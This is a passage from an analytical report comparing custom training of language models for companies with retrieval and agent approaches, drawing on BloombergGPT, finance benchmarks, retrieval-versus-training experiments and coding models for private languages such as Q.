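The table sorts the reported causes by what might remove them. None of the studies tested the remedies, so the last two columns are a judgement based on how the methods work.

| Cause | Reported by | Could custom training fix it? | Could retrieval or agents fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks company knowledge | Challapally and colleagues | Yes, especially private languages and habits | Yes, if someone has written it down |
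| Poor or inaccessible data | RAND, University of Queensland, Pereira and colleagues | No, it needs good data to begin with | Partly, by connecting scattered files |
| Unclear or badly chosen goals | RAND, University of Queensland | No | No |
| Poor fit with the workflow | Challapally and colleagues, Pereira and colleagues | Partly, by teaching procedures | Partly, by linking the model to existing systems |
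| Cost of data and infrastructure | RAND | No, it usually adds to the initial cost | No, but it costs less to start |
| Untrained or unwilling staff | Challapally and colleagues, Baslandze and colleagues | No | No |

Missing knowledge is the only cause of failure that training could largely fix, and retrieval could often fix it too. The studies don't report how many failed projects needed knowledge that retrieval could not supply.

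Custom training could make some of the other problems worse, because it would add work for companies that already struggle to keep their data in order. Budgets are also tight. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. That might pay for one or two machine-learning engineers, far fewer than Thomson Reuters used. About 30% of these firms, however, planned to spend over $1 million.

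### Why a high failure rate is not enough

Suppose that 75 out of 100 pilots with general models fail. Missing company knowledge could explain this, but so could reluctant staff or badly chosen tasks. Finding out would require the failure rate of similar projects with custom-trained models. If 75 out of 100 of those also failed, missing knowledge was probably not the cause. If only 40 failed, that would be strong evidence for Mistral's case, provided that the two groups of projects were otherwise alike.

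Companies that train their own models usually would not be comparable to those that rent one. Patience describes Forge customers such as ASML, ESA and Ericsson as organisations that already have structured data and the technical staff to manage training. Such organisations might also succeed more often with a rented model. A fair test would give the custom and general models the same task and the same support from staff, and would let the general model retrieve the documents the custom model was trained on.

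None of these studies makes that comparison. Challapally and colleagues compared bought tools with built ones, and Pereira and colleagues left out companies that never succeeded. RAND's researchers had no comparison group of projects using rented models. The EVE team tested a model before and after custom training, with and without documents, but they measured the quality of its answers. A company could get the same improvement and still have its project fail because employees kept using ChatGPT.

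## BloombergGPT: a company model trained from scratch

In March 2023, researchers at the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model trained from random weights. Few companies have done this since. Unlike a typical Forge customer, Bloomberg paid for every stage of training itself, and it published detailed results. Later that year, other researchers compared them with GPT-4's.

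### What Bloomberg trained

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion weights and the collection of 709 billion tokens built to train it. Financial text made up 51% of the collection, and the rest was general public text such as Wikipedia, books and computer code.

Little of the text in the financial half was private to Bloomberg. Web pages that Bloomberg chose for their financial content made up 42% of all the training data. News (mostly from other publishers), company filings and press releases added another 9%, and Bloomberg's own articles and analysis only 0.7%. The project therefore tested the value of specialised text more than the value of a company's private data.

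The researchers chose the model's size using a published rule for dividing a computing budget between more weights and more text. For Bloomberg's budget, the rule gave about 50 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Even Bloomberg, after four decades of collecting documents, did not have that much financial text. The researchers could have made up the difference with general text, but they wanted at least half of the collection to be financial.

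Training took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 processors. The team stopped after 569 billion tokens because the model was no longer getting better at predicting text it had not seen. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents an open-source alternative, estimates that the computing took 650,000 processor-hours and cost $2.67 million. Those hours match the length of the final run, so the estimate leaves out failed attempts, staff and data.

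### Results against the open models of 2022

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general open-weight models: GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tests and averaged 62.5 out of 100. BLOOM was next with 54.4.

BloombergGPT's lead was much larger on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, in which a model judges whether a text is good or bad news for a particular company or country. This requires some financial knowledge, since a headline about 10,000 job cuts sounds bad but may please investors. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, and the best of the other models averaged 35.8. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test documents, without the correct answers, were probably in BloombergGPT's training text.

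The model also did well outside finance. It averaged 61.2 on general reading comprehension, 11 points ahead of the best of the three other models. That is a bigger lead than it had on the public financial tests, so some of its success in finance probably came from better training overall. Training it took about three times as much computing as GPT-NeoX and nearly one and a half times as much as OPT. The internal tests are better evidence that the financial text itself helped.

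### The comparison with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg's paper came out. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the five public tests and compared the scores with Bloomberg's published ones. They also included small models, each trained for one task.

The first four rows of the table give F1 scores, which combine the share of the correct answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers.

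| Task | Best of the three open models | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 53.1 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 79.4 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
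| Answering questions about company earnings | 36.3 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by as much as 35 points. BloombergGPT also beat ChatGPT on headlines, but that comparison is shaky because Bloomberg's version of the test had nine categories and the version Li and colleagues used had six.

BloombergGPT kept its lead over GPT-4 only in finding the names of people, places and organisations. Financial training probably wasn't the reason, since GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half its size, did just as well. The test also had only 98 samples. An older statistical method, which researchers had trained on agreements similar to those in the test, clearly outperformed all three models.

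The small specialised models in the last column easily beat GPT-4 on headlines and names and nearly matched it on sentiment. So in 2023, a company with one narrow, repetitive task could still gain from training a model for it, at a tiny fraction of what Bloomberg spent.

### Why the general models did better

Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT because they were larger. OpenAI has not published their sizes, but scale also includes the amount of training text, and BloombergGPT had little by later standards, about 11 tokens for each of its weights. The larger Olmo 3 model, which cost about as much to train in 2025, was trained on well over 100 tokens per weight.

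Post-training probably also mattered. BloombergGPT was a base model, and its developers left training on instructions and preferences for future work. On the news sentences, BloombergGPT and the three open models all scored between 45 and 51 when given five examples, while ChatGPT scored 78 without any. ChatGPT's lead probably came more from understanding what the question asked for than from knowing about finance. General models had also become better at working through problems. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning on a related test of financial arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 69% to 78%. Wu and colleagues had not used this technique with BloombergGPT.

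Bloomberg's model also went out of date. To show what it knew, Wu and colleagues asked it to name chief executives. It correctly named Jane Fraser at Citigroup, while GPT-NeoX gave her predecessor. It also named the head of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, the month the paper came out. Retrieval can supply a new name, but it cannot bring an older model's reasoning up to the level of a newer one. Bloomberg would have had to train again to achieve that, and *FinGPT* lists the cost of retraining among BloombergGPT's main weaknesses.

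### What the comparison leaves open

Li and colleagues could not run Bloomberg's internal tests, where BloombergGPT's lead had been largest. GPT-4 may well have outscored BloombergGPT on those too, but no published result shows it.

The comparison also has little bearing on how most companies would train a model today. Bloomberg started from scratch with a 2022 design and did no post-training. It did not try continued pre-training of a strong open-weight model, which would have shown how much its financial text added to an already good model. Few such models existed at the time. Meta's LLaMA came out while Wu and colleagues were writing their paper, and they had not received access to its weights.

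Companies that train large models now often begin with someone else's, as Thomson Reuters did for law. The Chinese financial technology company Du Xiaoman built its finance model, XuanYuan 4.0, from an open-weight base model with 36 billion weights (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *FIRE*). The company continued the model's pre-training on financial text, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, to limit forgetting. It then used supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks from its own business. Forge sells much the same sequence, so BloombergGPT's failure to keep up with GPT-4 is weak evidence against Forge.

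BloombergGPT is stronger evidence against training from scratch. Bloomberg had more suitable text than almost any other company, and the money and staff to use it, but a general model immediately outperformed its model on most public tests.

### What Bloomberg uses now

When BloombergGPT launched, Bloomberg's chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, expected it to support "many new types of applications", according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Three years later, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, Wayne Barlow, called it "a research model" and said that no Bloomberg product uses it. Barlow's comments appeared in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*, which covers the AI agent that Bloomberg is adding to the Terminal, its data service for traders and investors.

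The agent, ASKB, combines commercial models, open-weight models and small custom models that Bloomberg builds. According to Fortune (2026), the commercial ones include Anthropic's, and ASKB sends each query to the cheapest model that can handle it reliably. Edwards told an audience at the investment bank Jefferies that Bloomberg keeps testing models and moves work between them, because "we’re not tied to any one model" (Jefferies, *Insights from Bloomberg*).

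Bloomberg therefore still trains models, but it no longer relies on one large model of its own. Barlow said small models are useful where speed matters, but did not say how Bloomberg trains them. These small models may be closer to the single-task models in Li and colleagues' comparison than to BloombergGPT.

ASKB gets Bloomberg's information mainly through retrieval. It searches news, market data and research from more than 800 providers, and software can check whether a number in an answer came from the cited source. Edwards told Fortune that good tests were "the make-or-break" of a useful system. Bloomberg took bond specialists, equity analysts and journalists off their usual work to write tests and judge answers, which Edwards described as a way to build their tacit knowledge into the agents. Bloomberg uses that knowledge at least partly to choose and correct models that other companies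 trained, whereas Mistral would put it into a model through training.

Outsiders can't tell how well this works, because Bloomberg does not publish ASKB's accuracy. Bloomberg also has a commercial reason to stress data over models, since it sells data.

### Finance models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have kept releasing finance models, most of them built on open-weight models. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these finance models on 28,860 questions based on real requests from users of financial platforms. GPT-5 answered 61.5% correctly, while the best finance model, Dianjin-R1, answered 35.7% correctly. Two human experts averaged 84.8%.

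GPT-5 is probably far larger than Dianjin-R1, so it is fairer to compare Dianjin-R1 with other open models. Dianjin-R1 has 32 billion weights, and its developers built it on Qwen2.5, a general open-weight family. It scored almost the same as a general Qwen2.5 model more than twice its size, which suggests that the financial training helped. But Qwen3-32B, a newer general model of the same size as Dianjin-R1, scored 41.3%.

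*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to spot errors in financial documents. A smaller version of Dianjin-R1 did better than the Qwen2.5 model it came from, but its F1 score was only 15.8, compared with 40.0 for Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size.

These results illustrate the argument that general models improve until they overtake specialised ones. Suppose custom training adds ten points to a model's score on some task, and new general models gain five points a year on it. The custom model's lead then lasts two years, minus the time it took to build, unless its owner retrains it.

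The argument depends on general progress improving performance on the task in question. New models get better at arithmetic, long documents and following instructions, so they improve at many financial tasks without special training. They do not learn a bank's private rating scale that way, though they may get better at applying it when the rules are in the prompt. A lead based on private knowledge could therefore last longer than one based on public financial text.

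These tests of finance models don't show how a strong recent model would do after training on a bank's own records. Guo and colleagues attribute the models' weak results to training data drawn mainly from open financial datasets and to narrow coverage of the business, such as only customer service questions. Many of the models are also small. In *RealFin* (2026), all five finance models in the main comparison broke down on complex calculations from China's accountancy exam, but four of them had 13 billion weights or fewer.

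One specialised system has beaten frontier models. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system from Samaya AI, a start-up that builds research software for investors, on 220 research requests written by finance professionals. Samaya's system met 56.0% of the marking criteria at an average cost of $1.81 per request. Claude Fable 5, the best of the general models, met 49.2% at $4.06. These costs include only language model use, not Samaya's search tools or data index.

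Samaya's system combines custom models with its own search engine, data and tools, while Claude Fable 5 used a simpler open-source set of six tools. The tools made a large difference even with the same model. GPT-5.5 scored 20.7% with web search alone and 43.5% with the six tools. The researchers credit the surrounding software more than the model. They did not report testing Claude Fable 5 inside Samaya's software, so their results don't show how much the custom models added.

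Samaya also wrote the benchmark and kept about 4,300 similar requests for its own development and future releases. If it used them to improve its system, that system had an advantage over the general models. A company could get a similar advantage by collecting thousands of examples of its own work and using them either to train a model or to improve the search and instructions around a rented one.

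## Experiments comparing retrieval with training

Samaya's results in finance did not show how much its custom models added. Researchers can answer that kind of question with controlled experiments. They put a set of documents in a model's input for one test, train the same model on those documents for another, and ask the same questions in both. Until 2024, retrieval did better in most of these experiments. Training methods have since improved, and in some recent experiments training did better, either alone or combined with retrieval.

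### Early results from 2023 and 2024

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three small open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each. To find facts the models had not seen, the researchers collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from this text, and the researchers checked them and kept 910. They then either let the models retrieve passages or continued pre-training them on the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

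| Model | No new information | Retrieval | Training on the text | Training with ten paraphrases | Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Training on the original text barely helped two of the models and left Llama 2 below chance. Training on ten reworded versions of each passage worked better, and accuracy rose with each added paraphrase. Retrieval still led by 19 to 31 points, and models with both did worse than models with retrieval alone.

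The test suited retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage and the search only had to find that passage. Ovadia and colleagues also tested older subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, which were probably covered in the models' pre-training data. Retrieval had a smaller lead on these subjects but still beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that training a model on new facts can also make it hallucinate, or give false answers. They varied how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that agreed with its existing knowledge, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

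Later researchers have looked for the cause. According to the review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), one group found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If a company trained a model on the fact that Dubois approves travel, the model might then name Dubois when asked who approves purchases. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues found that their model's wrong answers contained material from facts it had learned later.

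Commercial fine-tuning services had trouble with new knowledge too. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested several of them and, according to a later study by BMW researchers, found that they struggled to generalise beyond the training examples. This fits the claim by Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, that such services are not enough for customers, but it does not show that deeper training would be enough.

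### How EntiGraph turns a few documents into many

Paraphrasing had helped, so Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, looked for a way to generate more varied training text. They started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Earlier projects had used at least ten thousand times as much text for continued pre-training.

Their method, EntiGraph, first asks a language model to list the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then takes these entities in pairs and groups of three and asks the model to write about how they relate in that document. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so one short text can produce more than 1,300 new ones. Each prompt includes the original document, which makes the model less likely to invent things.

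Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 times the length of the originals. They continued pre-training Llama 3 8B on the new text, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting. They then asked the model 4,609 questions about the articles, each with four possible answers. The questions named the article and its author so they made sense without the text.

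Without seeing the articles, the model answered 39.5% correctly before training and 56.2% after. With retrieval, the original model scored 60.4% and the trained model scored 62.6%. Training alone therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and combining the two gave slightly more than retrieval alone. Training on only the original articles made the model worse, and adding simple paraphrases soon brought diminishing returns.

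The researchers also tested GPT-4, which scored 51.3% without the articles and 86.1% with the right article in its prompt. A company using the small model with retrieval would have gained far more by switching to GPT-4 with the full article than by training the small model.

### Why a model needs many restatements of a fact

Suppose a manual's only sentence on night repairs is "The duty engineer signs off night repairs at the Lyon plant." Training a model on it makes "night repairs" more probable after "the duty engineer signs off". But an employee is more likely to ask who has to approve a repair in Lyon at 2 a.m. That question uses different words and needs the fact in the opposite direction, from the repair to the engineer. Models often fail at this, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to say what B is. With retrieval, the whole sentence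 is in the prompt, and the model can use it in either direction.

Restatements can also spell out what follows from several facts together. If another page of the manual says that the duty engineer cannot authorise electrical work, a generated text can state that night-time electrical repairs need someone else's approval. Yang and colleagues describe this with a simplified mathematical model, in which a document is a network of links between entities. After $t$ generated texts, the share of all possible links that the language model knows is roughly

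$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the document states outright, and $C$ is the further share that a reader could work out from them. A fraction $\mu(k)$ of the links that can be worked out have a chance $a_k$ of appearing in each new text. At $t = 0$, the model has learned only the share $p$. Links with a high $a_k$ soon appear and the rest take much longer, so progress slows. The share learned never exceeds $p + C$, because rewriting a document cannot add information that nobody could deduce from it.

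Companies tend to write each rule down once, so training a model on their files as they stand would probably teach it few of those rules. In *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), versions of Llama 2 trained on a 300-page history book correctly answered only 29% to 39% of multiple-choice questions about it, depending on the training method.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, estimated how much generated text a model must train on to match retrieval on the articles that Yang and colleagues used. The estimate was 102 times the length of the original articles for a model with 14 billion weights, and 813 times for one with 1.7 billion. At the lower ratio, a company with 10 million tokens of documents would have to generate about a billion tokens.

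The computing is affordable. Han and colleagues estimate that their most expensive run, which generated 700 million tokens and trained an 8-billion-weight model on them, took 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The estimate assumes the processor always runs at its theoretical top speed, so the real time would be several times longer, but the run would still cost far less than an engineer's monthly salary.

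Checking the text is harder, since nobody can read 700 million tokens. If the model generating the text gets a rule wrong, it may repeat the mistake in hundreds of texts. Better methods may reduce the amount of text needed. *DKL* (2026) presents a method that outperformed earlier training methods with substantially less generated text.

### Experiments in which training beat retrieval

Han and colleagues also have the strongest results in favour of training. They mixed equal amounts of generated study documents and generated questions with explained answers. The documents mainly taught facts. The questions also taught facts, and gave the model practice in recalling what it had learned. Even questions about unrelated medical records improved its learning of the articles and stories.

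They compared this training with a retrieval system that picked 128 passages, ranked them again and put the best eight in the prompt. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Documents | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Articles and stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Patient records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
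| Patient records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Company financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Company financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training alone beat retrieval alone in five of the six cases, each time by less than five points. Combining the two won in all six cases and beat retrieval alone by 5.9 points on average. This supports Mistral's argument that agents use retrieved documents better when the underlying model has already been trained on the material. EVE, the Earth science model, gained a similar amount when it had documents to work from.

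### An Amazon experiment with the opposite result

Six months later, Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon (2026) published *Where Should a Document Live*, a comparison that used some of the same material and one of the same models, Qwen3-8B. They began with the easiest case, in which the document containing the answer is already known. They compared putting the whole document in the prompt with training the model on questions and answers about it. Another model wrote the questions, and the model being trained wrote the answers with access to the document.

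They also tested a method that falls between the two. When a language model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and uses them as it writes. A "cartridge" is a trained, compressed set of such numbers, which software can load in place of the document. The model's own weights stay the same.

| Where the information was | Patient records | Articles and stories | Earnings reports | IBM support notes | Average of five document sets |
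|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (question only) | 37.5 | 43.6 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Cartridge | 81.1 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| Added weights (LoRA) | 75.3 | 73.7 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 69.0 | 72.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

The results vary with the kind of question. On questions about IBM's technical support notes, which mostly call for a description of a fix, training did as well as giving the model the document. On questions about earnings reports, where the model had to find exact figures and calculate with them, LoRA scored almost 18 points lower than giving the model the document. A company should be especially wary of relying on a model's weights for prices, limits and dates.

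Training did much worse when the system did not know in advance which document it needed. The researchers had trained a separate set of added weights for each document, and they averaged the sets for the documents the search found. With three documents, the score on the support notes fell to 23.5. Training one set of weights on all the documents, which is closer to what a company would do, raised the score only to 40.0. Cartridges stayed at about 71 and were the only method that did about as well as ordinary retrieval.

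The two teams probably disagree because each tested a weak version of the method it found worse. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B eight passages, and it scored 69.2 on the articles and stories and 73.7 on the patient records. The Amazon team gave it the whole document, and it scored 82.5 and 87.4, well above anything Han and colleagues achieved by training. Some of that difference comes from the test conditions, since the Amazon team supplied the correct document and allowed longer answers. For training, the Amazon team generated only 20 questions per passage and no study documents, probably much less material than Han and colleagues used. Neither experiment compares the best available training with the best available retrieval.

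Whole documents cost more to process. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that the model has to read the text again for every question. In their tests, a single document took up 1,000 to 11,000 tokens. Caching, in which the provider saves the results of reading a text and reuses them, reduces this cost. A company that asks a very large number of questions about a stable set of documents has the most to gain from training or cartridges.

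### Agentic search

Most of these experiments used a single search. An agent can read the results, search again with different words and open the full document. *AgenticRAG* (2026) applies this approach to companies' knowledge bases. In Samaya's finance test, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high with six tools as with web search alone. Han and colleagues did not test an agent, so it is unclear whether their trained models would still outperform one.

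Training methods are improving too. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-weight model generate its own study strategies for company financial reports, then trained it on the resulting text. The model answered 26% of questions correctly on FinanceBench, which tests knowledge of those reports, compared with about 10% after ordinary fine-tuning. The following year, the models that Han and colleagues trained scored 52.6% and 55.5% on the same benchmark.

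Those models all had about 8 billion weights. A company that rents a frontier model can give search tools to a much stronger one.

### Tests on real company documents

*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with light fine-tuning at BMW, using two collections of the company's text. One contained 2,168 sections of car manuals, and the other contained 3,456 internal reports about quality problems. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from both. The researchers fine-tuned models on more than 10,000 of these pairs per collection and kept others for testing. Retrieval was more accurate than fine-tuning, and on the manuals it made the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B as accurate as GPT-4o.

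The quality reports are a good test of Mistral's argument about private vocabulary. They contain many abbreviations, part numbers and error codes, and GPT-4o classified 16% of their words as unusual, compared with 1% in the manuals. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions about these reports did not make the models cheap enough to use, while retrieval did. But GPT-4o was fine-tuned on only one pass through the training examples, and the experiment did not include continued pre-training. The BMW result is therefore stronger evidence against light fine-tuning than against what Forge offers.

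Sturm and colleagues measured the full cost of getting a correct answer, including employees' time:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1 - R(1-S)}$$

$G$ is the cost of running the model once, $V$ the cost of checking its answer, and $H$ the cost of having a person find the answer instead. $S$ is the chance that the model is right, and $R$ is the chance that the user tries again after a wrong answer. The researchers set $V$ at $0.10 and $H$ at $1.

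If users never try again, the formula becomes $G + V + H(1-S)$. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% then saves 30 cents per question. Putting ten quality reports in the prompt adds about 3,900 tokens, which cost roughly one cent at the GPT-4o price the researchers used. Retrieval was the most expensive method to run but the cheapest overall, because people had less to correct. On the quality reports, a model without company information cost $1.43 per question, more than having a person do the whole job.

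An experiment at a heating company in Beijing provides better evidence for training. In *Wnuan*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turned the company's internal documents into about 221,000 questions and answers. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-32B on these and about 107,000 general examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 56,000 questions that the model still got wrong. For the final test, company staff wrote 707 questions about policies, standards and operating situations.

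With no documents in its prompt, the model's share of acceptable answers rose from 52.8% to 80.1% after the supervised training, and to 91.5% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 67.8% under the same conditions. "Acceptable" includes partly correct answers. A panel of language models graded the answers, although it agreed with a company expert on 90.5% of a sample.

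These large gains on real internal knowledge come from the kind of extensive post-training that Mistral recommends. They also show that a frontier model cannot guess a company's procedures. But GPT-5.4 had to answer from memory, which no company would require in practice. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5.4 the same documents to search.

The improvement from reinforcement learning is surprising because researchers often say it cannot teach new facts well. The model had already seen the facts in supervised training, so reinforcement learning may have made it better at recalling them.

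Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a training service, describes a less successful attempt in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). It trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, and the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%. The model still got more than half of the answers wrong, too many for it to be much use as an assistant. It was much smaller than the one in Beijing, and the company does not say how a retrieval system would have done on the same questions.

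### What training did to other abilities

Thinking Machines' model also got worse at following instructions, and its score on a standard test fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training text was ordinary chat, the score fell only to 79%, but the model learned less about the company. The researchers then used a method called on-policy distillation to restore instruction-following. The trained model answered general requests, and the original model calculated how probable each token in the answers was. Training on those probabilities brought the instruction-following score back to 83%, and the score on company questions ended at 41%.

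The Beijing model had a milder version of the same problem. Its average on three general tests fell from 88.6 to 83.4, mostly because it followed instructions less well.

Results conflict on whether LoRA prevents this. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues at Amazon found that it preserved general abilities at every size they tried, but Thinking Machines found that it learned less and still damaged instruction-following. The amount of new material may explain the difference, because the Amazon team trained each set of added weights on a single document, while Thinking Machines used a whole collection.

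Training in stages can also help. In *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026), Qwen3-4B reached 50.5% accuracy on one set of documents with a staged method, compared with 42.4% with plain fine-tuning, and it also did better on all three general tests. The gains were smaller for some other models. A company can limit forgetting, but it has to pay for the extra training and test for abilities unrelated to its documents.

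### When retrieval fails

The accuracy of retrieval depends heavily on how well the company has organised its documents. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared retrieval with a method of writing facts into the weights of two small models. When each entry in the search index was one clear sentence, retrieval gave 97% to 99% correct answers, while the weights alone gave 82% or 90%, depending on the model's size. When the index contained longer passages, retrieval did worse than the weights. A wrong passage could make the smaller model give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without retrieval.

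Real company records are messier than either index. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests models on workplace records, many of them images, that change over time and sometimes contradict each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, answered 52.6% of questions correctly with ten retrieved records and 68.0% with fifty. In a breakdown by type of evidence, it scored 83.3% when the answer was in one text record, 51.5% when it had to combine two or more, and 25.6% when it had to combine text with images.

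A search index alone is unlikely to solve these problems, and there is little reason to think training would. A model trained on contradictory records learns the contradictions, and it no longer has the dates and file names in its prompt to determine which version is current. The point about training is a guess, because the benchmark does not include models trained on the records. Stronger general models might help more, since the best open-weight model scored only 50.3% with the same fifty records.

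In other cases, retrieval adds little. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about fusion science. Retrieval raised the score of a small Gemma 4 model from 34.7 to about 49, but hardly helped GPT-5.4, which had probably learned most of the relevant science in pre-training. A general model would not have learned the contents of a company's private files that way.

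### Tasks other than recalling facts

Training looks better than retrieval for teaching a model how to do a task. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) compared the two methods on seven personalisation tasks, such as choosing tags for films. For each task, the researchers trained a small set of added weights on some users' records and tested it on other users. Training beat retrieval on six of the seven tasks, by 3 to 19 points, even though it used no data from the test users. The largest gap was on film tags, where accuracy was 46.8% with training and 27.8% with retrieval.

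The exception was a task in which the model had to decide which of two papers a researcher had cited. The only clue was the researcher's earlier writing, so the general skill was not enough. Training alone scored 53.6%, retrieval alone 54.9%, and the two together 71.6%. The combination was also best on the other six tasks. This suggests using training to teach the model the task and retrieval to supply the details of each case.

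Few of the other experiments test anything like this. Most test whether a model can give one fact at a time, always one that somebody has written down. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues say they did not test skills such as reasoning or coding, which training may affect differently. None of these comparisons tests whether a model can write programs in a language it has never seen, carry a job through many steps in a company's own software, or judge when a case deserves an exception to the rules. Mistral's argument is strongest for this kind of work, because a company often has no document that explains how to do it.

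## Private and rare programming languages: C3 AI, Morgan Stanley and Ericsson

The case for custom training looks strongest for programming languages that hardly appear in public text, such as the private ones that Salamanca said Ericsson and the hedge funds use. A model's skill in a language is also easier to test than its knowledge of company policies, because a computer can run the code and check the result.

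### C3 AI's Type System

The American company C3 AI sells a platform for building business software that uses AI. Programmers on the platform describe customers, machines and other things as "types", each with its own data and operations. The rules for defining and connecting these types make up C3 AI's Type System. Lorica reports that the Type System does not appear in public training data, and that retrieval alone gave a pass rate of 11% on C3 AI's internal coding test. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60%, but took roughly two minutes to respond.

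C3 AI trains its own model, Narwhal, for this kind of work. A small data-science group builds it from open-weight models and has built five generations as stronger open models appeared. The group could use the company's own code, documentation, internal tests and feedback from products in use. Narwhal handles coding, documentation and customer support specific to C3 AI, and the rest of the platform works with any model.

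Lorica concludes that the general models had the information but had not really learned how C3 AI's system worked. That fits the score of 11% but fits the score of 60% less well, because agents and tools removed more than half of the failures without any training.

To justify its cost on this test, Narwhal would have to score well above 60%, or score about the same in much less time. Lorica gives figures only for frontier models, so they don't show whether Narwhal does either. He doesn't name those models, and one from 2025 would be a weak baseline by late 2026. C3 AI designed the test and sells AI software, so it benefits if customers believe its own model has an advantage.

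### Morgan Stanley's models for Q

The bank Morgan Stanley has published a much fuller account of a similar project. In *Technical Report* (2025), its researchers and the AI company Prime Intellect describe how they trained open-weight models to write Q, the main language of a database that financial firms use to analyse market data. Q is public, but it is terse and unusual, and firms keep most of their Q code private.

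No established test of how well models write Q existed, so the team built one from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises with Python solutions and test cases. They had a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights translate the solutions into Q, and kept the translations that produced the right outputs. After every 20 new solutions, they trained the model on the collection so far and used the improved version on the remaining problems. At first, the model wrote the solutions and the tests together, and many bad solutions passed because the tests were trivial. The team then separated the two steps and checked the final collection by hand. It had 678 problems, and they set aside 136 for testing.

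They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes in three stages. Continued pre-training used about 1.5 million tokens of public Q code and documentation, far less than the other projects described so far. The gains were small. In one trial, a model with 7 billion weights solved 7 of the 136 test problems after this stage.

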